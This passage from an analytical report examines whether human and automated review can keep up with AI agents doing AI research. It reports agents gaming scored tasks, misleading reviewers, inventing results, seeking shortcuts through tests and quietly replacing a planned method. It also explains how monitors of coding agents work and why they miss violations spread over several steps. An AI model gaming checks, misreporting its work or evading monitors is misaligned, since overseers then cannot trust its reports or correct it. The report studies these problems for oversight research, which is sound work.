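People who skip the intermediate steps also learn little about the alternatives that agents rejected. Someone who reads a report recommending rule fourteen may not learn whether rule nine failed because the idea was bad or because the code had a bug. A researcher who had run the experiments would remember, and might try rule nine again when circumstances changed. Good records can partly replace this memory. Autoresearch keeps a log, and Abdelmoneum and colleagues require their agents to save plans, assessments and other named outputs that people can inspect.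 Somebody still has to read these records, at least to find out how many alternatives the agents tried, because that number affects how to interpret the winning result.

### Two hundred variants and no improvement

Suppose a team asks an agent to raise a model's test score by at least one point. The agent tries 200 independent variants, none of which has any real effect. Each measurement of a variant's gain has a standard error of 0.5 points, so about 95% of the variants will appear to change the score by less than one point in either direction.

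A single useless variant has about a 2.3% chance of showing an apparent gain of one point or more. If the agent tries 200 useless variants, it can expect four or five such gains (200 × 0.023 ≈ 4.6), and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.977²⁰⁰, or about 99%. The best of 200 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant should look about 1.4 points better (2.75 × 0.5).

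| Useless variants tried | Expected apparent gain of the best | Chance that at least one gains a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 21% |
| 50 | 1.1 | 68% |
| 200 | 1.4 | 99% |

The agent can now report that it has more than met the request. It has not cheated, and it may have run every experiment correctly. A person who reads only the final result has no reason to doubt it, but a colleague who knew about the other 199 attempts would probably ask for another test.

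For that test, the team measures the winner again with new test questions and newly trained models, so that the random error is independent of the first measurement. A useless variant has an expected gain of zero on the fresh test and only a 2.3% chance of gaining a point again. A real gain would, on average, appear again. Averaging four fresh measurements halves the standard error to 0.25 points and cuts the chance of a false pass to about 1 in 30,000.

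The fresh test works only if the team has not already used it to choose the winner. If the agent submits every variant that passed the first test, the chance that at least one useless variant also passes a single fresh measurement rises to about 10%. If it submits all 200 variants and picks the best, the fresh test has the same selection bias as the first. The team therefore needs to decide where to place checkpoints that control who can see and use the fresh test.

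A search this noisy can also hide a real improvement. If the example included one more variant, with a true effect of one point, that variant would come first only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, a useless variant would beat it by luck, and if the agent reported only the winner, the team wouldn't know that the agent had tried a better one.

Karpathy's larger model served as a partial fresh test of the 20 changes, and the 11% speed-up suggests that they had a real effect as a group. Testing them together could not show which ones mattered. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next and that Karpathy called such results "fragile". According to the same account, Karpathy acknowledged that hundreds of experiments on the same held-out text could end up fitting that text instead of improving the model.

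### Who answers for unreviewed work?

If an unreviewed change does harm, it may be unclear who is responsible. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers an access-management system that fails because of an error no human saw. The engineers who designed the process, the AI model's supplier and the product's seller could each be liable, but existing legal frameworks assume that somebody looked at the work. Disclosure would not help customers much, because even if a seller truthfully said that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it and the satisfaction score passed a threshold, no industry standard defines a sufficient score.

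A customer would presumably pursue the seller first, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Inside the organisation, Bodkin and colleagues propose that whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. This identifies a responsible person but does not ensure that they understand the work. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it. A research lead who approved rule fourteen after reading one page would be in that position.

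Some researchers at frontier developers already describe their own work in similar terms. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research" and that he barely looked at raw code any more. His colleagues would presumably still expect him to answer for his results. Other researchers may work differently.

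### The compiler comparison

Programmers have long relied on machine-written code that few of them ever read. A compiler translates their programs into instructions for a processor, which lets them concentrate on what their software should do. Specifying only the features they want might move their attention one step further, from code to users' needs and the ways a system could fail.

StrongDM's experience gives this argument some support. Its engineers built copies of other companies' services, which would previously have cost too much, and used them to test behaviour that a reviewer could easily miss when reading code. Stanford Law School criticises the method but accepts that agent-written code may be better than human-written code.

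The comparison works best when people have already decided what behaviour they want and a program can check it. Lütke used a variant of autoresearch to speed up Liquid, Shopify's software for building web pages from templates. Willison reports that about 120 experiments made Liquid's main operations 53% faster, and that the agent's script ran the existing test suite as well as the speed tests. The agent had to make the software faster without changing what it did, which is close to what an optimising compiler does. The default problems in *Infinity Machine* are suitable for a similar reason. If a correct program can check a mathematical object exactly, an object that passes is valid however many attempts the agent needed to find it.

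For most other work, the differences between agents and compilers matter more. A program in a conventional language largely determines what the compiled version will do, whereas a request in English leaves many of those decisions to the agent. StrongDM released its coding agent, Attractor, as three specification files with no code, for people to give to an agent of their choice. Two users who do this will probably get two different programs, so a bug that one of them finds may not exist in the other's program, while users of the same compiler benefit from one another's bug reports. StrongDM's agents also looked for shortcuts through the tests that their code had to pass, which an ordinary compiler does not do and has no access to the tests to attempt. When agents both write and judge the code, the judges may have the same blind spots as the writers.

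Mistakes in AI research can also be harder to repair than those in ordinary software, where a company can often fix the program and release a new version. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw in research code or data may carry over into a trained model, where nobody may be able to detect it and correcting it requires retraining.

The comparison with compilers is weakest for experimental results. A compiled program runs at the same speed however the compiler produced it, but what a measured improvement means depends on how researchers found it. A gain of 1.4 points is fairly good evidence that a change works if it came from one planned experiment, but chance alone would produce the same gain in the best of 200 attempts. Someone who sees only the specification and the final score can't tell which of these happened.

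## How well do automated checks replace human validation?

Automated checks could supply some of the information that a final score leaves out. For every experiment, a program can count the attempts and a reviewing agent can read the log. These checks work well when people can state in advance what a correct result is, but they are much less dependable for judging whether an experiment was a fair test or whether a conclusion follows from it. Adding more AI reviewers also helps less than one might expect, since they may all miss the same errors.

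### Four kinds of check

Developers use four main kinds of automated check. A test suite runs the code on cases somebody chose in advance. An AI code reviewer reads each code change. An AI paper reviewer reads the written report, much as a journal referee would. A monitor follows the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. The table applies each one to the boilerplate filter.

| Check | A fault it should catch | A fault it could easily miss |
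|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The filter crashes on an empty page. | The filter discards song lyrics, and no test page contains any. |
| AI code reviewer | The code counts repeated lines wrongly. | The code is correct, but repetition was a poor sign of boilerplate. |
| AI paper reviewer | The report claims a gain from a single training run. | The report leaves out 199 failed attempts. |
| Monitor | The agent copies test questions into the training data. | The agent misreads a result in good faith. |

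A test suite is easy to rerun, and its results don't depend on anyone's opinion. The strictest tool of this kind is the proof assistant, which checks every step of a mathematical proof so that nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that automate research and finds that the clearest successes pair a language model with an automatic check. In FunSearch, for example, a model proposes programs, and the system runs each one and measures the result. This has led to advances in mathematics. However, an automatic check can apply only the criteria people gave it.

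An AI code reviewer can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes to its codebase and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a substantial gain, though the other two thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer raised. It also attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the result is weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote, which is now most of the code.

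### What monitoring catches and costs

OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It sends suspicious cases to people. Blockchain News reports that the monitor caught every case that employees had reported on their own, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out any case that both the employees and the monitor missed.

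A monitor that reads a session afterwards can't stop forbidden actions. Blocking them as they happen can, but this may miss violations that span several steps. In July, OpenAI argued that checking actions one at a time no longer suffices for agents that work for hours or days. An agent might open a file of test questions, write some training examples an hour later, and then submit a training run. Each step could be permissible on its own, and only someone who followed all three would see that the agent had trained the model on the test questions.

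OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The expanded system covers all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all use of Astra. It reads the models' reasoning and internal state and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes the company's estimate that monitoring takes "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored".

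Inference is the computing a model uses when it runs, as opposed to when it learns. For every 100 units of computing that the monitored agents use, OpenAI uses about 20 more to monitor them. The company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate how much computing monitoring takes overall. If the system covered half of all inference, monitoring would add about 10% to total inference computing.

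Neither company has published the share of all violations that its monitors catch, counting those that nobody noticed. To estimate that share, a developer would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitor found.

### When a score settles the question

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, complying with a disguised harmful request or inventing claims that a source did not support. Public benchmarks already measured all ten, so the research problem came with its own tests.

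For each kind of behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closed half the gap.

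The researchers made this score hard to game. It combined results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give. A separate evaluator held the test questions and disqualified any method that significantly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

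The agents succeeded on all ten problems. In every case, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in longer conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered a lot.

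Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it benefited from luck.

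Several monitors checked for cheating. Before an agent could train anything, one monitor read its code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's written description of the method. The agent had to finish this description before seeing any results, so it could not invent a justification later. After each run, a third monitor read the full record.

The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as involving cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases involved more than one kind). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised, and Chen and colleagues note that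 their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### When somebody has to judge

Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse on research that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the kind it was built to handle. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

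The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering and started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but abandoned those ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables tried a handful of signals, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

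Each agent could consult an AI reviewer that had access only to the finished paper. Across fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that examples were hand-picked. But it listed these fundamental faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. It was also too generous, usually giving a "Weak Reject" to work the experts considered clearly unacceptable. A second AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

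Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell from the first reviewer's seemingly correct verdict whether it can distinguish good papers from bad, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, so a proper test would also need good papers.

The study has other limits. It covered two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, saw nearly all the same weaknesses, and plans further tests with newer models.

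Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had similar trouble with models from 2025. They built a pipeline of six agents, each handling one stage between the first idea and the outline of a paper, and used Claude Code to run the experiments and write the text. Of four research attempts, one failed during the experiments and two during the evaluation of the results.

In one failed attempt, the plan called for combining two specific methods. Training hit time limits after 1% of its steps, and the coding agent switched to a simpler, more familiar method that it described as more efficient. A test that checks only whether the code runs would have passed the new version. Detecting the switch required comparing the new version with the plan, as one of the monitors in the Chen study did. Trehan and Chopra had an agent for deciding what to do after a failure, but they rarely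 used it because people had usually stopped the experiment already.

The fourth attempt led to a paper at an experimental conference for research by AI systems, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Three AI reviewers scored the paper 4, 6 and 4, and a human expert gave it 4, a borderline acceptance. The AI reviewer that gave the 6 found "no significant weaknesses", while the other two criticized its narrow scope and the human expert wanted stronger comparisons. A pipeline that relied on one AI reviewer could therefore have received either verdict. People had also edited the paper to tone down its claims before review, so the reviewers did not see the agents' raw work.

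### Why a clear score helps so much

Chen and colleagues used the same model as Kirgis and colleagues, so its general ability can't explain why one study went so much better than the other. The studies used different software and standards, and writing a publishable paper is harder than raising a score, but the most obvious difference is the feedback. In the scored study, a bad idea got a low score within the hour and the agent tried another, so many quick attempts could make up for poor judgement. In the open-ended study, when an experiment failed, the agent had to work out without a score whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

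People had also done much of the judging before the scored study began. They decided which behaviours mattered, validated the benchmarks and chose which abilities the methods had to preserve. A method could still have won if it damaged an ability that nobody measured, such as writing in another language. The automated checks could therefore be only as good as this earlier human validation.

Open-ended work also takes much more effort to check properly. The strongest AI reviewing tool in the Kirgis study cost $60 per paper, whereas expert grading took days, which is why the study covered only two papers. A developer with hundreds of agent-written reports to check each week will be tempted to use such a tool, whether or not anyone has shown that it works.

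Outsiders often can't check automated research either. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 20 (83%) release their code. Only nine (38%) release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run, and only nine report any method for checking whether a result is new. Nine systems run in a closed loop, using their own results to decide what to do next. Ding and colleagues found outside validation of that loop in only one, which predates language-model agents. The figures for novelty checks and autonomy are approximate, because two people who coded the same systems agreed on these less often than on released files.

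### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

A developer that doesn't trust one AI reviewer might use three. If each misses 20% of defects and their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of defects get past all three.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 defects are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because the same training left them with the same false belief. Each reviewer still misses 200 defects, including the 100 invisible ones and 100 of the 900 visible ones (one in nine). If the misses among the visible defects are independent, all three will miss about 900 × (1/9)³ ≈ 1.2 of them. About 101 defects (10.1%) therefore get through, more than twelve times as many as before.

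| Number of reviewers | Defects missed by all, if misses are independent | Defects missed by all, if 100 are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 100 |

A team that tested each reviewer separately would measure the same 20% miss rate in both situations and might assume it was in the better one. To find out which one it was in, it would have to give all three reviewers the same known defects and count how many all three missed.

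The calculation also suggests that adding a reviewer with different blind spots can catch more of the remaining defects than adding a more accurate reviewer with the same ones. With two AI reviewers that share the blind spot, 111 defects get through, and a third reviewer of the same kind reduces this only to 101. Adding instead a person who misses half of all defects, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to about 56. The person's misses may not be unrelated, however, if the person reads the AI reviews first and is inclined to believe them.

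Real pipelines reuse the same model for several roles. In the Chen study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked their code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. Nobody knows how much its blind spots overlapped across these roles. The unseen benchmarks offered a different kind of protection because they measured how the trained models behaved and didn't rely on another review of the code.

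### Adding up correlated evidence

The same problem arises in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, when a developer combines many experiments into one judgement about whether a new model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this judgement could be badly wrong even if each experiment is sound on its own and no agent tries to deceive anyone.

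Bowkis and colleagues imagine agents of one generation helping to study the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Nobody can measure this directly without giving the model a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as tests of honesty. They must then judge how much each test reveals about real behaviour and how much the tests depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at both, and therefore consider human approval weak evidence that the assessment is correct.

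Research results can depend on one another because agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

For example, suppose a developer has no idea whether a model is scheming and puts the chance at 50%. Ten papers each describe a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so the developer can lower the estimate to about 0.1%.

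But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. A scheming model would then have slightly more than a 10% chance of passing all ten, and the developer should put the chance of scheming at about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change this figure, so the developer needs a test that doesn't depend on that theory.

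In practice, the developer doesn't receive a list of shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers may depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. A developer could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever selected them, possibly an agent.

Most fields eventually correct such mistakes because later experiments fail. A mistake about the safety of a powerful model might be corrected only after the model is released. The argument is therefore much stronger for safety research than for work like the boilerplate filter, where the next training run provides a new measurement. Even there, some flaws may pass unnoticed into later models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also has correlated errors. They expect automation to make these errors harder to spot, but they don't measure how often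 this happens. Chen and colleagues, who cite the argument, accept that their own success may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

### Errors that people missed

Still, AI review finds many errors that people overlook. Anthropic reports that it found the bugs behind the company's own incidents, and that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software during the first weeks of a security project called Glasswing. Any earlier human review of that software had left these flaws in place. There were so many that fixing them became harder than finding them.

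Agents that share a model do not always miss the same errors. In the Kirgis study, the lead agents had instructions to double-check their subordinate agents' work. The researchers read the logs and found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result. The lead agent had caught every one before the final draft. One lead agent also found a statistical error in a replication that had briefly seemed to overturn its main result.

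In these examples, as in the scored tasks, once somebody points out a bug or a misreported number, others can usually confirm it by running the code or reading the log. The examples are therefore weaker evidence that AI reviewers can make the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, such as whether a test of honesty helps predict how a model will behave after release.

They also support adding AI review more than they support removing human review. Anthropic's analysis took bugs that its engineers had missed and estimated how many Claude would have caught. A company that wanted to stop reading its agents' code would need to know what share of the bugs caught by people would have been missed by Claude. The analysis can't provide that figure because it used bugs that had caused incidents, which excludes any that engineers caught in time.

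## Why does the remaining human review catch less?

Adding AI review to human review should catch more errors, provided that people keep reading as carefully as before. Agents make this difficult because they produce more work than reviewers have time to read. People who delegate the work may also lose the ability to judge it, or never acquire it. The evidence on volume is fairly strong, but the evidence on judgement comes mostly from short experiments, older research on automation and researchers' own accounts. Some experienced users may simply have found a better way to direct their attention.

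### More changes than anyone can read

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes a week, a person needs 30 minutes to review one properly, and the team has 80 hours a week for review. Reviewing every change properly would take 500 hours, the full working week of more than twelve people. The team can review 160 changes (16%) properly and merge the other 840 unread, or it can give each change 4.8 minutes. It could also hold every change until somebody has reviewed it properly, but the queue would grow by 840 a week. After ten weeks, 8,400 changes would be waiting, enough to occupy the reviewers for another year.

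To compare the options that keep work moving, suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and that a proper review finds 70% of these faults while a 4.8-minute skim finds 10%.

| What reviewers do | Hours needed | Faults found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Skim every change | 80 | 5 |
| Properly review 160 changes chosen at random | 80 | 5.6 |
| Properly review the 160 riskiest, if these include half the faults | 80 | 17.5 |
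| Properly review every change | 500 | 35 |

Choosing which changes to review by risk triples the number of faults found, but somebody has to know where the risk is. The boilerplate filter determines what text the next model learns from, but it might be only a few dozen lines of tidy code, so a team that ranked changes by length would probably leave it unread.

If the agents' output doubles and the reviewers' hours stay the same, the reviewers can either properly review 8% of the changes or skim all of them for 2.4 minutes each. A tool that halved the time a proper review takes would only bring coverage back to 16%.

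### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company met its target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

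| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. These figures imply that reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, perhaps 1.7 times as many. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share grew from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

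Reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers received more comments on average than human ones, although they merged faster. Review at the company therefore seems to have become less thorough because reviewers had so much more to read, rather than because they were especially lenient towards agents.

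Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. Their share would probably have risen if thinner review had let more bad code through. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled pull request merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The merge rate also fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality because the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

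He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They accept that they cannot rule out some harm to quality, since their measures don't capture unfixed defects, service failures or code that has become harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones because they did not have the company's records of reported problems.

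A low revert rate is also more reassuring for this company than it would be for an AI research team. The company sells an online customer-support service to other businesses, whose customers are likely to complain when it breaks. When a filter removes song lyrics from an AI team's training data, nobody complains, so the team doesn't revert it.

### Fewer comments per line in open-source AI projects

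Frontier developers do not publish how closely their staff review code, so Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI projects on GitHub, where developers share and review code. Their sample covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

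They measured how many merged pull requests were reviewed by a person other than the author, and how many comments those reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code. They also separated out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The table draws on their monthly figures.

| Type of pull request | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
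|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| Fleet operators | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Outside the fleet accounts, people reviewed nearly as large a share of pull requests as before. Weighting each repository by its number of regular contributors removes the gap between AI and non-AI pull requests, so a few busy repositories may account for it. The share reviewed for fleet operators also fell much less in repositories that were active throughout the study, where people still reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in June.

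Comments per line fell much more clearly, by more than half, mostly because pull requests got longer. Excluding fleet accounts, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to more than 600 in June 2026, while the number of comments on each one fell by about a quarter, from roughly 1.5 to 1.1. In total, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments a month on nearly five times as much code. As at He and colleagues' company, people did more reviewing than before, but the amount of code grew faster.

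Comments are also only a proxy for attention. A reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say, or leave a trivial comment after reading ten lines. An AI reviewer may already have made the comment a person would have written. The line counts include files that software generated automatically or developers copied from elsewhere, which need less discussion. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a fall in such measures does not prove that people understand less, and that stable measures do not prove that they understand enough. They recommend using the measures to decide where to look more closely, and propose comprehension audits for that purpose.

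The data cannot isolate the effect of AI. Comments per line fell almost as much on pull requests with no detected AI use. Some of those pull requests probably still contain AI-written code, because detection relies on traces that many tools do not leave. Bodkin and colleagues found such traces in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, a figure they treat as a minimum.

### Approving without checking

People with too much to read also begin to read less critically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people supervise machines and applies it to agents. Besides automation bias, it discusses other habits that weaken supervision. With anchoring bias, people agree with a system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading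 the requests closely.

Approval fatigue is understandable. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one of the requests is a mistake. A user who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.5% of the time. Checking each request for one minute would take more than three hours, and on most days the user would find little. If the bad request causes no visible trouble, the user has no sign that the habit is unsafe.

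Anchoring matters more as automated review spreads. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI tool reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end of the study. When the tool has already passed a pull request, the human reviewer starts from that result and may look for reasons to agree. If so, the human review adds much less than it would if the person had read the code before seeing the tool's result.

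Experienced developers also take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, they treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work. But in one of Trehan and Chopra's failed experiments, the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one, and anyone who read only the plan would have missed the change.

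Mitchell and colleagues doubt that reviewers can easily switch between skimming routine changes and concentrating on important ones, as a manager might ask them to do. They draw on the theory that people make routine decisions quickly and by habit but need slower, deliberate thought for critical analysis. A reviewer who has just approved forty harmless changes is poorly prepared to notice that the next one needs careful thought.

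However, Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A reviewer who expects to explain an approval later may therefore read more carefully, but won't have more time to do so.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that automation creates for the people who supervise it. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose skill and awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in.

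Engineers can lose debugging skill and awareness of a system's current state independently. An engineer who has not debugged training code for a year may be slow to find a fault in it, even with every record available. An engineer who debugs code daily may still struggle to understand a system if an agent has made 300 changes to it since they last looked. The first needs practice and the second needs time to catch up, but there is no time for either during a crisis.

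The best experimental evidence on programmers who use AI concerns people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to write two short programs with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library that helps programs handle several jobs at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete and correct solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested how well they understood concepts, read code and found errors. The quiz left out questions about writing code because AI can easily fix syntax errors.

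The engineers with AI scored about 50% on average, compared with about 65% for those without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. If the assistant had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The gap was largest in debugging, a skill people need to check an agent's code. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to rule out chance. Some participants spent more than 30% of their available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

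How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six patterns of use. Engineers who had the assistant write code and then worked to understand it averaged 86%. Those who asked for explanations along with the code averaged 68%, and those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The other three groups averaged between 24% and 39%. However, only 26 people had the assistant, so each group was tiny. The engineers also chose how to use it, and those who ask good questions might have learned more under any conditions.

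This experiment shows that people can fail to gain a skill, but it does not show that experts lose one they already have. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior. They used a chat assistant for half an hour, whereas researchers now spend months handing whole tasks to agents. Delegating to an agent involves less contact with the code, so the effect on learning could be larger, but the study did not test this.

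Other experiments fit the same pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that AI help can repeatedly raise people's immediate performance while leaving their later unassisted ability unchanged or lower. The effect depends heavily on how the interaction is designed. The paper's main concern is that the systems now tracking AI adoption record how people use the skills they have, but largely miss whether new people are acquiring them. Pull-request counts have this problem, since a junior engineer can merge twice as much code without learning anything. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

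Many developers believe they are learning more. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what kinds of work AI had opened up for them. They described learning new skills with AI and writing down knowledge they had kept in their heads, so that it could guide the agents. About 37% of responses described work the developer could not do before.

These self-reports cannot show how well the developers would do without AI. They do make a general decline in skill seem less likely, because people may lose one ability while gaining another. But people may be poorly equipped to check work they couldn't previously do themselves. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI most when they step slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Choudhuri similarly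 concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, and that developers must continually supply the missing judgment.

### When approval becomes empty

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and judge each request for permission as an expert would. Few people can keep this up, so most start approving requests by habit. They then get less practice at weighing evidence and considering alternatives, and they lose track of what the agent has done, which leaves them less able to make the next difficult decision.

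They also warn that training could create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if users approve confident summaries without reading the work behind them, models may learn to write confident summaries. That would make the next round of work harder to judge.

This position paper assembles evidence from many settings rather than following overseers of AI research over time. Some of the studies it draws on concern essay writing and other tasks far from programming. Each step is plausible, and several have experimental support, but we don't know how quickly they would combine to weaken a team of expert researchers.

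Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that this decline has a critical point, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise as a level of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty. Suppose a research lead approves three filters over a year. They have recently written similar code, so they see at once that the first one will discard song lyrics. They understand the second after an hour of questions. By the third, they know only what is in the agents' report, although their signature looks the same on all three approvals. They can still refuse the third filter, but they have no independent reason to do so.

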